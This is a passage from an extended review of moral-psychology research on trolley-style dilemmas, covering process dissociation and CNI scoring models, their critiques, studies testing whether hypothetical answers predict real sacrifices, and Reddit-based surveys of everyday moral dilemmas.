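One reason for caution is that the high-psychopathy group's estimates are close to those expected from random clicking, which would give a *C* of 0, an *N* of 0 and an *I* of .50. Suppose that half of the group clicked at random and the other half answered like the low-psychopathy group. The group's *C* would then be about .14, almost exactly the observed value. But its *N* would be about .15, which is above the 95% confidence interval for the observed *N* (−.05 to .05). Careless answering could therefore explain much of the difference in *C* between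 the two groups, but it explains the difference in *N* less well.

### Do participants accept the story as written?

Both methods depend on researchers and participants agreeing about which outcome is better and what the norm requires. Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that researchers and participants often disagree about these things.

In the virus dilemma from the first of the 2017 studies, 29% of participants would give the lethal drug to stop a deadly virus, and 24% would give it to prevent stomach cramps. Only 52% would send the student home for treatment in the version where the norm and the consequences are both supposed to favour it. The small difference between 29% and 24% may reflect doubts about whether the drug is needed, rather than indifference to whether a virus kills children. When Baron and Goodwin gave the dilemma to their own participants,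 some suggested keeping the student in quarantine or flying in specialists from her home country. Someone who thinks quarantine would work has no reason to give the drug to prevent either deaths or cramps, so the model would classify this person as insensitive to consequences.

Baron and Goodwin call an answer "perverse" if it goes against both the norm and the better outcome. In two experiments with 100 people each, they asked participants what they would choose, which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. In the first experiment, 26% of answers to one congruent version of the virus dilemma and 40% of answers to the other were perverse by the researchers' classification. Only 7% and 9% were perverse by the participants' own judgements of the outcomes and rules.

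These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Participants chose first and classified the options afterwards, so some may have adjusted their view of the outcome or the rule to fit their choice. Baron and Goodwin call this "belief overkill", and their second experiment suggests that it is common. In eight of its items, the norm and the consequences were supposed to conflict every time, a correlation of −1. Participants' own ratings of the two correlated at +0.37 on average, so they tended to think that the rule and the outcome favoured the same option. This is as much of a problem for the conventional score, which also relies on people seeing a conflict.

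Carelessness also plays a part. In the second experiment, shorter response times went with more perverse answers (a correlation of −0.63).

Gawronski and colleagues reply that participants don't need to think consciously about norms, only to respond *as if* they accepted the researchers' classification. As evidence, they point out that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies and that *N* was above zero in every group except the one selected for high psychopathy.

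This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The model uses three unknowns to explain four rates of action, so the data can test essentially one prediction, that changing the outcome shifts people's answers by the same amount whether the norm forbids or requires the act. In the study of 198 people, the shifts were about 20.6 and 20.4 percentage points, an impressive match. But the match doesn't show that people accepted the stories. The model could still fit if a third of participants trusted quarantine in all four versions of the virus dilemma. And for *N* to be above zero, participants need only agree with the researchers more often than they disagree.

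Gawronski and colleagues checked their six basic dilemmas one by one and found that one had failed. In it, participants decide whether to approve a ransom for a journalist whom guerrillas will otherwise behead, when the guerrillas would spend the money on weapons. The researchers had assumed that a norm requires saving the journalist, but Baron and Goodwin had objected that there is also a norm against paying ransoms. In six of the eight original studies, changing the norm made no difference to answers on this dilemma, and in the other two it had the opposite of the intended effect. Gawronski and colleagues now recommend dropping the dilemma. Doing so changed the result of only one of 24 comparisons between groups.

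### Is avoiding action a moral principle?

Baron and Goodwin also object to treating a preference for inaction as separate from deontology. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and someone who follows it will often do nothing. People who refuse a vaccine that kills some children but would save more are rejecting the utilitarian option, whether or not they refuse because they dislike acting.

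To score high on *N* in the CNI model, a person must both refuse to kill and feel bound to step in to save people. Many deontologists, like Foot, think the duty not to kill is much stricter than the duty to save. Someone who shares that view may refuse to kill a patient for organs without feeling equally bound to stop another surgeon from doing it. The model would wrongly attribute part of this difference to a general preference for inaction.

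It is also hard to reverse the norm without changing something else. For example, stopping another surgeon means overruling a colleague who may know more and may retaliate. Baron and Goodwin think this is probably the model's hardest problem, because researchers can't easily make a duty to prevent killing as strong as the duty not to kill.

Gawronski and colleagues answer that the model needn't assume equally strong norms, since *I* will reflect any imbalance between them. But they concede that *I* may reflect an aversion to causing harm rather than a general reluctance to act, and that their names for *N* and *I* can mislead. This makes the motives harder to separate, because *N* doesn't include all of a person's respect for moral norms and *I* may include some of it.

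### Which motive comes first?

In process dissociation, concern for outcomes gets the first chance to decide, and harm aversion matters only if it doesn't. The order could just as well be the other way round:

P(refuse, incongruent) = *D*

P(refuse, congruent) = *D* + (1 − *D*)*U*

Carl and Emil's answers are the same as before, but both now have a *D* of .30. Carl's *U* is .93 and Emil's is .43. Carl still cares more about outcomes than Emil, but he is no longer more averse to harm. The answers can't show which order is right, because both orders reproduce them exactly.

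The order matters for the claim that moral people are high on both motives. In the reversed model, *D* is 1 minus the conventional score, so if moral identity is unrelated to the conventional score, it is also unrelated to *D*. The finding that moral people have higher *D* may therefore depend on the order, although the finding that they have higher *U* doesn't. The finding that callous people have lower *D* is safer, since they accept more sacrifices.

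Gawronski and colleagues argue that the usual order of the motives best fits Greene's theory, in which deliberate reasoning can override an emotional reaction. They add that the order describes which motive determines the answer, not which one occurs first. Baron and Goodwin find it implausible to rank the motives at all, because people seem to notice the conflict between them immediately.

When Gawronski and colleagues reversed the order of *C* and *N* in the CNI model, 21 of 24 comparisons kept the same statistical significance, and no difference changed direction. The high-psychopathy group still scored lower on both. In the original order, the gap in *N* was much larger than the gap in *C* (.36 against .14), but in the reversed order the two were similar (.27 against .23). So it is fairly safe to say that people high in psychopathy are less sensitive to both norms and consequences, but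 not that they differ mainly in their sensitivity to norms.

### What happens when the dilemmas are clear

In a second paper, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) raise a problem that better-written dilemmas would make worse. If the congruent dilemmas are so clear that everyone refuses every harm that isn't worth it, then P(refuse, congruent) is always 1. The method then adds nothing to conventional scoring, because *U* becomes 1 − P(refuse, incongruent), which is the conventional score, and *D* is 1 for anyone who refuses at least one sacrifice.

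Baron and Goodwin illustrate the point with a choice between two cancer tests. A health provider can give everyone a test that saves 1,000 lives, or give a randomly chosen half of its members a better test that saves 1,100. The first option is fairer but saves fewer lives. In the congruent version, the test for everyone also saves more lives, so hardly anyone has a reason to choose the other. If people split evenly on the first version and nobody gives a perverse answer, *C* is .50, *N* is 1, and there is no way to estimate *I*. In Baron and Goodwin's experiment with cases like these, perverse answers largely disappeared.

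The algebra supports Baron and Goodwin's claim that Gawronski and colleagues' model needs perverse answers. Process dissociation can distinguish Carl from Emil only because Emil accepts eight harms that aren't worth it and Carl accepts one. Gawronski and colleagues had denied the claim, arguing that what matters is how answers change from one version to another.

Those eight answers may be good evidence that Emil is callous. He may also have been in a hurry, or have thought the harm would do more good than the researchers intended. Attention checks can help rule out haste, and asking people what they expect to happen can help test the second possibility, as long as they aren't just justifying a choice they have already made.

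### Newer evidence, and the problem of scoring one person

If the models work, they should distinguish groups that score alike on a conventional test. A conference study of 964 people by Ng, Ong and Gawronski (2024), *Empathy, Trait Autism and Alexithymia, and Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, is encouraging. People with more autistic traits gave more weight to utilitarian considerations but were no less concerned about deontological ones. Psychopathy shows almost the reverse pattern, yet both groups could score high on a conventional test.

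Simpson also tested process dissociation by relating *U* to how much money people put into a shared pot that benefits the group, in what is called a public goods game. People with higher *U* gave more, whether *U* was measured with dilemmas about sacrificing others or about sacrificing oneself. Simpson found the same result again in a study whose plan was registered in advance. Careful reading doesn't obviously make people generous, so this is some evidence that *U* reflects a moral tendency. Telling participants to rely on reason also raised both kinds of *U*. This suggests that reasoning increases *U*, which Patil and colleagues' correlations couldn't establish. But when Simpson pooled the answers of 1,418 people, each kind of *U* split into two components, so even *U* may not be a single trait.

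Most of this evidence is about averages, and estimates for individuals are much less precise. The original 24 CNI dilemmas are too few to score one person reliably, so Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski wrote a longer set of 48. Even with that set, comparing one half of the test with the other gives reliability estimates of .65 for *C*, .67 for *N* and only .35 for *I*. If Maria took the test, her scores would give a rough idea of her sensitivity to consequences and norms, but very little idea of whether she prefers inaction.

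A more precise score would not identify Maria's motives either. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* describes the process dissociation estimates as "patterns of responding", not as philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms. Gawronski and colleagues similarly say that *N* in the CNI model could reflect conscious thoughts about rules, revulsion at causing harm, or something else. A high *C* would mean that Maria's answers change when more lives are at stake. They might change because she cares about those lives, or because she thinks a sensible person is supposed to count them.

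## Do the answers predict what people do when the harm is real?

Maria's answers might predict what she would do even if nobody can tell why she gives them. This is called predictive validity. Researchers can't stage a real trolley dilemma, so they have tested it with smaller harms, such as electric shocks, missed meals and lost money.

Predictive validity depends on whether a test predicts which people are more willing than others to sacrifice one person for many, not on whether it predicts the average. If real stakes made everyone more willing, a written test would underestimate the average but could still identify the most willing people. The averages could also match even if individual answers didn't predict individual behavior.

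### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, put students at Ghent University in front of two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. Then the experimenter started a timer. When the time ran out, no mouse got a shock, and a second experimenter explained the deception.

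One to two weeks earlier, the students had rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten ordinary dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 5, and filled in questionnaires on psychopathy, empathy, moral identity and enjoyment of thinking. Of the 208 who did this, 15 never came to the laboratory, one withdrew after seeing the set-up, and 192 took part. Another 83 students rated the same dilemmas, read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

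Only 16% of the students with real cages in front of them left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 34% of those who imagined the situation. Bostyn and colleagues see this as a problem for Greene's dual-process theory. Live animals should provoke more emotion than a paragraph about them, and in the theory emotion pushes people towards refusing to sacrifice the one. But both cages held live animals, so the students might have felt for the five as well as the one.

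The dilemma ratings predicted what students said about imagined mice, but didn't significantly predict what they did with real ones. In Bostyn and colleagues' study, each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing (the chance of pressing divided by the chance of not pressing) by 2.14 in the imagined version and by 1.35 in the real one. For an average student, that is a rise in the chance of pressing from 66% to 81% with imagined mice, and from 84% to 88% with real ones. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no link in the real version by 5.6 to 1.

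None of the personality questionnaires predicted who pressed the button, including the one for psychopathy, which had correlated with the dilemma ratings at 0.24, much as in earlier research. Bostyn and colleagues infer that students who pressed the button did so out of "a genuine concern for the greater good". But the lack of a link with psychopathy doesn't show that benevolence drove the choice. Some students may have pressed because they thought the experimenter expected it, or because they found it hard to do nothing with a button in front of them and a countdown running.

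The ratings did predict how students felt about the choice. Among those who pressed, each extra point of approval for sacrifices went with pressing 1.4 seconds sooner. Among all students, each extra point went with 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas seem to reflect how much a sacrifice troubles people, even if they didn't predict who would make one.

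### Was there really no link?

The study drew several published commentaries, and two of them reanalysed the data. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly, and it was not significant (p = 0.32). The study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the result doesn't show that the groups were alike either.

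Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that they designed the study to test the real choices, not to compare the two groups. They put the chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imagined version, an odds ratio of 2.14, at 97% or more. But the published odds ratio for the real choices, 1.35, and its test statistic imply that the chance was only a little more than half. The same figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7, so the real choices are compatible both with no link and with one as strong as in the imagined version.

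Evans and Brandt also calculated a Bayes factor of 3.47 in favour of no difference between the real and imagined versions. Bostyn and Roets replied with a Bayes factor of 5.11 in favour of a stronger link in the imagined version, and concluded that a stronger link was about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. This comparison looks mistaken, because the 5.11 seems to compare a stronger link with a weaker one, while the 3.47 compares no difference with a difference in either direction. When both hypotheses are tested against the same alternative, the data favour no difference over a stronger link by about two to one, which is weak evidence.

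In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) scored the dilemmas differently. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal, and the new score was the difference between the two ratings. Its association with the real choices was close to statistically significant (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077). It was significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. The Bayes factor was 0.95, which is almost no evidence either way on whether the score predicts the choices.

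Bostyn and Roets object that subtraction treats a student who approves of both options like one who approves of neither. They are also right to distrust a borderline result from a reanalysis. But the evidence for "no link" is weak if it disappears under another reasonable scoring method. In their reply, they call the study "far from conclusive" and accept that there may have been a small effect, but maintain that the dilemmas have little predictive value.

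Plunkett and Greene also think the whole test misses the point of trolley dilemmas. They compare it to criticising the Müller-Lyer illusion for failing to predict how good someone's eyesight is. In that illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Nearly everyone sees it, and it is useful for studying what human vision has in common. This is a good defence of Greene's original experiments, which compared the switch with the footbridge. It doesn't support using Maria's score to describe Maria, although Plunkett and Greene think the dilemmas can also be used that way, especially with process dissociation.

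### Mice, suspicion and judgments

*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford, 2019) raised objections that no reanalysis could settle, including that mice aren't people. Bostyn and colleagues had anticipated this objection and cited research suggesting that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders. They had also found that students' empathy for animals, and for mice in particular, was unrelated to their choices.

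This doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone can consistently believe that we should minimise the total suffering of animals but may not sacrifice one human being for others. They would press the button but refuse to push the stranger, and the mismatch would reflect their moral view rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

The dilemmas also asked what was appropriate, while the experiment recorded what students did. A student might shock the single mouse despite thinking it wrong, just as some people say they would push the man but judge it wrong. Colman and colleagues argue that moral judgments are worth studying whether or not they predict behaviour, and that Bostyn and colleagues should also have asked for a judgment about the real mice. Bostyn and Roets agree that hypothetical judgments have value of their own, partly because people use them to assess one another's character.

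It is also unclear whether the students believed the story. Colman and colleagues ask whether "the participants or the experimenters" were deceived. Many students know about Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people thought they were giving a stranger dangerous shocks but nobody received any, so they may have suspected that the harm was fake here too.

During the debriefing, students rated how certain they had been that no shock would come. The average was 55%, and only 12 students were completely certain. Hindsight may have raised the average, because students gave their ratings in the same session in which they learned the truth. Most students felt very uncomfortable, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7. Leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results, but students' doubts still make this a weaker test than one with real shocks.

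### Meals for children and money for oneself

Other researchers avoided deception by using harms they could really cause. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) note in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* that hypothetical dilemmas about losing a job, income or property produce the same pattern of judgments as dilemmas about death. Researchers can therefore run a trolley problem with real losses.

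In one such experiment, which Colman and colleagues describe, Gold, Colman and Pulford told participants that five children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, in which case one other child would lose a meal instead. The results went in the opposite direction from those of the mouse study:

| Experiment | Sacrificed the one (real) | Said they would (hypothetical) |
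| --- | --- | --- |
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 84% | 66% |
| Meals, British participants | 80% | 91% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 49% | 73% |

In the meals experiment, real stakes made both British and Chinese participants less willing to intervene. The hypothetical answers correctly predicted which group would be more willing, but they underestimated the gap between the groups, which was 18 points in the hypothetical version and 31 points in the real one.

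Bostyn and Roets think the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. The children were far away and would miss the meals weeks later, and the experiment itself paid for those meals, so the orphanage gained food whatever participants chose. Losing an extra meal may not feel like being harmed. That could explain the different results, but it doesn't show which experiment better models the footbridge dilemma.

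Gold and colleagues later added a version of the footbridge case, in which participants could save the five meals by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. More people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph, as in ordinary trolley research. But the number of people who clicked the switch did not differ significantly from the number who dragged the photograph. People's judgments of whether the act was right were still related to what they did.

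Colman and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people said they would give up more money to spare someone a mild electric shock than they gave up when the shocks were real. Colman and colleagues suggest that people who are calm when they answer misjudge how they will feel in the moment.

Evans and Brandt cite this experiment alongside the mouse study as evidence that people are more willing to be utilitarian when the consequences are real. That describes the experiment poorly, because FeldmanHall's participants kept money for themselves even though doing so caused another person pain, and utilitarianism doesn't recommend that. The experiment does show that people can overestimate their own kindness, which matters when studies of impartial beneficence ask people to imagine donating.

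### Real shocks to people

The best evidence comes from Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. In two studies, 794 participants had to decide whether two people would get a painful but safe electric shock or a third person would get it instead. The three possible victims were working with the experimenters, but the shocks were real.

In an experiment Bostyn describes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants first answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including a trolley case and one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. A participant could do nothing, or go over to the third person, make eye contact and redirect the shock by pressing a button on that person's shoulder. Participants then watched the shocks and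 faced the same choice again.

Unlike in the mouse study, the hypothetical answers predicted the real choices. The connection was moderate according to the published abstract, but "only very modest" according to Bostyn's essay. The design also removes two objections to the mouse study, because the victims were human and there was no deception for participants to detect.

In the first study, some participants had to be close to the person they shocked and others could act from a distance, but this made no significant difference. In hypothetical dilemmas, closeness does matter. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports on two computer-based studies by Alfeo and colleagues, with 261 and 46 participants, in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone who seemed nearer. The effect appeared even when the act was always pulling a lever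 and only the visual distance changed.

Together with the photograph experiment, this raises the possibility that people distinguish personal from impersonal harm more in what they say than in what they do. It is only a possibility, because pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much gentler than shoving a man to his death, and failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none.

About a third of participants changed their choice in the second round. The figure was 35% in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with 438 participants. Most who switched wanted to spread the pain more evenly. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

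Bostyn adds that the first choice gave no information about the second. Two-thirds of people could still repeat their choice by chance. If 77% of participants choose option A in each round, and each person's two choices are unrelated, about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23) will switch and 65% will repeat their choice.

The reasons participants gave fit poorly with the standard labels "utilitarian" and "deontological". Some talked about reducing total harm or refusing to hurt anyone. Others left the shock with the pair because, as one put it, "they have each other". Conventional scoring would count that refusal as "deontological", although it rests on a comparison of how much the people would suffer. A utilitarian might make the same choice if pain really is much easier to bear in company. Another participant felt that fate had decided who sat where and didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim.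 This participant also refused, but out of a wish to stay out of the matter, which may have had little to do with a rule against harming people.

### Destroying other people's bonuses

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people on the tracks with money. The 301 online participants saw 15 scenarios with zero to five bags on each track. Each bag was another participant's $1 bonus, and the decision-maker's own dollar was safe. Participants could let the trolley destroy the bags on the main track or pull a lever to send it down the side track. A random draw later determined which scenario counted and whose decision applied.

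All of these people had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Dickinson checked whether those who had made a certain kind of choice on paper were more likely to make it with real money:

| Choice with real bonuses | Added chance if the person had chosen similarly on paper | One-tailed p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimised losses in every scenario | 13 points | 0.003 |
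| Minimised losses whenever both tracks held bags | 7 points | 0.058 |
| Failed to prevent a larger loss at least once | 18 points | 0.035 |
| Pulled the lever at least once when this saved nothing overall | 13 points | 0.072 |

A link that lasts four years or more is impressive, but the table supports only a cautious conclusion. Dickinson planned the one-tailed tests in advance, which is legitimate when a theory predicts a direction, but only the first row is significant on the more usual two-tailed test.

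The second row is the closest match to a sacrificial dilemma, because someone loses no matter what the participant does. Its effect is the smallest of the four and isn't significant even on the one-tailed test. The first row also includes scenarios in which one track was empty, so the participant could save everybody. People who didn't may have been careless or spiteful. The stronger link in the first row could therefore partly reflect a stable tendency to read carefully, although the link remained when Dickinson adjusted for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

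Dickinson's percentages imply that only 14 of the 301 participants ever failed to prevent a larger loss, so the 18-point estimate rests on very little data. About 87% minimised losses whenever both tracks held bags, which is unsurprising with only $1 at stake. Someone who would never kill one person to save five may see nothing wrong with costing one stranger a dollar to save five strangers a dollar each. Each choice also had only a small chance of counting.

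Dickinson also expected people with "dark" traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism) to make more harmful choices, but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to let a larger loss happen. They were also somewhat more likely to minimise losses in all the scenarios with bags on both tracks (90% against 83%, p = 0.06), which is weakly consistent with Bartels and Pizarro's finding. In the mouse study, psychopathy did not predict people's choices. So far, the link between callousness and "utilitarian" choices looks weaker when the harm is real, though callous people have little chance to differ from others when the harm is a shock to a mouse or a lost dollar.

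### How well could anything predict one choice?

In 2018 Bostyn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, that there was "a disconnect" between hypothetical judgment and real behaviour. Seven years later, much the same research group reported that hypothetical answers do predict behaviour. The results could differ even if people had not changed, because a single choice is a very noisy measure of a person's dispositions.

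A student's choice about the mice depends partly on stable attitudes and partly on the moment, including whether she had understood the instructions, how the mice were behaving and whether she froze. Psychologists describe the effect of such noise with a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the choice)

Reliability here runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). For the ten dilemmas in the mouse study it was about 0.86. Nobody knows what it was for the choice, since each student made only one. The formula also assumes graded scores, and a yes-or-no choice carries less information. When 84% of people choose the same option, even a perfect predictor that follows a bell curve can't correlate with the choice above about 0.66. The following figures include both limits:

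| Assumed reliability of the tendency behind the choice | Highest possible correlation | Correlation if the true link is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

So a strong link between people's stated attitudes and their behavior could show up as a correlation of 0.15 or 0.2. The odds ratio of 1.35 from the mouse study corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.26. That interval includes zero, but also most of the values in the right-hand column.

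The number of participants matters for the same reason. If the observable correlation is 0.15, a study of 192 people will find a significant result about 55% of the time, and a study of 794 people about 99% of the time. Finding no prediction in 2018 and modest prediction in 2025 is therefore close to what we would expect if a small study and a large one measured the same weak correlation. But the later studies had human victims and real shocks, so sample size may not fully explain the difference. It also remains unclear whether the answers predict what people do to mice, and Dickinson, citing a 2025 replication of the mouse experiment, calls the results mixed.

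In the second round of the human shock studies, people's first decisions about three people in a room did not predict their next decisions about the same three people, so we can hardly expect a questionnaire from two weeks earlier to do much better. The second round wasn't an exact repetition, since some people had by then been shocked and others spared. To measure how much of the variation in single choices is noise, researchers would need each participant to make many real choices with different victims. If any two such choices correlated at 0.25, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.77, not far below that of the ten paper dilemmas.

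However, noise can't explain away every weak result. The same formula that reduces a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.15 also reduces a true correlation of 0.2 to 0.06, and we can't calculate the true correlation without an estimate of the choice's reliability.

Correcting for noise is appropriate when we want to know whether paper dilemmas reflect a real disposition. It doesn't help predict what Maria will do on one occasion, because the noise will be present then too. Suppose half of all people would redirect a real shock, and this choice has a correlation of 0.15 with their dilemma scores. If we learn that Maria accepts more sacrifices than the median person, our estimate of the chance that she redirects the shock should rise from 50% to about 56%.

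## How much of moral life do these dilemmas cover?

Even if we could predict perfectly what Maria would do beside a trolley track, we might still know little about how she treats her friends, her employees or her children. A test can measure one part of a subject accurately and still be misleading if it is named after the whole subject. An exam made up entirely of long division may test long division very well, but a school that reported the mark as "mathematics" would mislead the parents of a child who is good at geometry.

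A narrow test does less damage if the parts go together. Suppose that a moral outlook has five equally important parts, and that every pair of them correlates at *r* across people. A perfect measure of one part then captures this share of the variance in the total:

(1 + 4*r*) / 5

Among moral philosophers, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence correlated at 0.75 on the Oxford scale. If moral life had five parts, all correlated that strongly with each other, measuring one would capture 80% of the variance. At the general public's correlation of 0.14, measuring one would capture 31%, not much more than the 20% it would capture if the parts were unrelated. Nobody knows how many parts there are, but a narrow test is clearly riskier to use on the public than on philosophers.

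### Trolleys in courtrooms and classrooms

Conway thinks sacrificial dilemmas cover more of life than their plots suggest. In the Conway and Kahane exchange, he argues that police officers face them when they use force for the public good, judges when they lock up dangerous offenders, parents when they discipline their children, and professors when they fail students to protect standards. He adds that arguably every military decision in history fits the same pattern, including nuclear deterrence. He assumes that the people involved act fairly and in good faith, and admits that reality is more complex.

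In all of these cases, someone accepts a harm for a larger good. But the cases differ from the footbridge dilemma in ways that matter to almost everyone except a strict utilitarian.

| Situation | Who suffers | Who benefits | Difference from the footbridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prison sentence | A convicted offender | Possible future victims | The offender is guilty and is the source of the danger |
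| Failing grade | A student who didn't do the work | Other students, future employers | The student has no right to a pass |
| Parental discipline | A child | Mostly the same child | Nobody suffers purely for the sake of others |
| Hospital triage | A patient who doesn't get a bed | Patients who do | The doctor withholds help but doesn't kill |
| Bombing raid | Civilians near the target | Soldiers and civilians elsewhere | The deaths are a side effect, and the benefit is uncertain |

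Someone who refuses to push the stranger can consistently support prison for violent criminals, so a shared structure isn't enough to show that the dilemmas cover such judgments. Conway would also need evidence that people who accept more sacrifices in written dilemmas make different decisions when they sentence, discipline or command others.

His argument about the stakes is stronger. A general may face a sacrificial choice only a few times, but one such choice could affect more people than a lifetime of kept and broken promises. If we weight situations by their consequences instead of their frequency, sacrificial choices take up a larger part of moral life.

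Kahane agrees that such choices occur, especially in war and medicine, and deserve study. But he calls them "pretty rare" and asks why anyone would use runaway trains to understand them. Doctors sometimes have to make tragic choices, but a doctor who killed one patient to save five would be a murderer. A surgeon who rejects the transplant case may therefore be thinking of the law and her profession, and her answer may not show how she would allocate scarce beds.

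Kahane's own examples of moral dilemmas are quite different from trolley cases. Should you keep a promise to a friend if it will harm a third party? Should you send your children to a private school that other parents can't afford, or go on a luxury cruise when the money could save lives? He doubts that we can learn much about these questions from the psychology of trolley cases, and thinks anyone who believes we can needs to show it.

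Conway replies that moral psychology isn't as obsessed with dilemmas as Kahane suggests. He gives them only two of the 25 lectures in his undergraduate course, and the rest cover subjects such as blame, forgiveness and helping. That is a fair defence of the field, but the small share given to dilemmas also supports Kahane's point that a score based on them shouldn't stand for someone's whole moral outlook.

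The dilemmas don't even cover all hard choices about life and death. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a hospital director who has one liver for two dying boys. Counting lives doesn't help, and emotion is unlikely to favour one boy while reasoning favours the other, since the same value supports saving either one. Sacrificial dilemmas leave out conflicts of this kind because researchers designed them to set an emotional reaction against a calculation.

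### What people ask strangers about

No one has taken a census of moral problems, but an internet forum provides a large sample. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) examines "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users comment and vote, and after 18 hours the judgment in the top-scoring comment becomes the official verdict.

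Nguyen and colleagues collected 108,307 posts that met their standards for length and number of comments. They sorted the 102,998 posts from before 2020 into 70 clusters, using a program that groups texts by which words tend to occur together. Six of the researchers, including philosophers and computer scientists, then named the clusters, merged those with the same name and set aside three they couldn't agree on. This left 47 topics, which covered 93.5% of the posts.

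They also paid 285 online workers to read posts and choose the fitting topics from a short list. For posts from 2020, which the program had not been trained on, the workers chose at least one of its top two topics 82% of the time.

The two largest topics were communication and relationships. Others included family, friends, money, work, roommates, pets, manners and religion, and most posts combined at least two, such as family and money. No topic matched the medical dilemmas in television dramas. Kahane cites the study as evidence that few real dilemmas look anything like a trolley problem. ANU, the Australian university where the researchers work, concluded that social scientists should pay less attention to life-and-death decisions and more to minor conflicts.

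However, the study can't show how rare sacrificial choices are, because the forum bans posts about violence. It also bans posts about reproductive autonomy, which rules out abortion, the subject for which Foot invented her tram driver example. Even without these bans, a doctor who had just turned away a dying patient probably wouldn't ask Reddit about it. The posts are better evidence of what sacrificial dilemmas leave out, since tens of thousands of people were unsure whether they had done wrong in situations where nobody had to harm one person to save several.

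Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied 369,161 posts from the same forum in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They classified posts by what the person might have done wrong, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had classified them by subject. Human coders labelled 5,090 posts, and a machine-learning model used these to label the rest. The final list has 29 types of dilemma, and a post can belong to several.

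The most common type, in 44% of posts, was doing something the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Overreacting to someone's behaviour came up in 36%, failing to do what someone in a relationship expects in 24%, and causing harm or offence by accident in 23%. Over 80% of posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as with a mother, boyfriend or manager. The people on trolley tracks are usually strangers, so the standard dilemmas leave out most of what people owe each other because of their relationships.

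Commenters condemned the poster more often for cheating (45% of verdicts) or lying (43%) than for deliberate harm (39%). As Yudkin and colleagues point out, the forum probably excludes the worst harms, so these figures don't show that people think lying is worse than violence. But honesty plays a large part in everyday moral judgment, and sacrificial dilemmas hardly involve it.

To find out whether Reddit users are unusual, Yudkin and colleagues asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. The same types of dilemma tended to be common in both groups (a correlation of 0.73), although accidental harm was the most common type among the Americans surveyed.

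This sample wasn't subject to the forum's rules, but it still provides little evidence about sacrificial choices. None of the 29 types covers harming one person to help several, so coders would have had to file such a case under something like deliberate harm. The sample is also too small to reliably include rare experiences. If one adult in 500 had such a story, a sample of 510 would include at most one example about three-quarters of the time.

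Another approach is experience sampling, in which people report on their lives at various moments during ordinary days. This relies less on memory and on what people choose to post. Yudkin and colleagues object that earlier studies of this kind used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five or six categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. In the Reddit data, several types of dilemma, including lying and violating someone's privacy, had almost no correlation with any of these categories, so a study that uses only them could miss much of what worries people.

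### Trust in leaders during the pandemic

Poor coverage of moral life can lead to bad practical advice. Earlier experiments found that people tend to distrust those who give "utilitarian" answers, but most of those experiments used dilemmas about instrumental harm. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto, Crockett and colleagues, 2021) tested whether leaders also lose trust when they argue for impartial beneficence.

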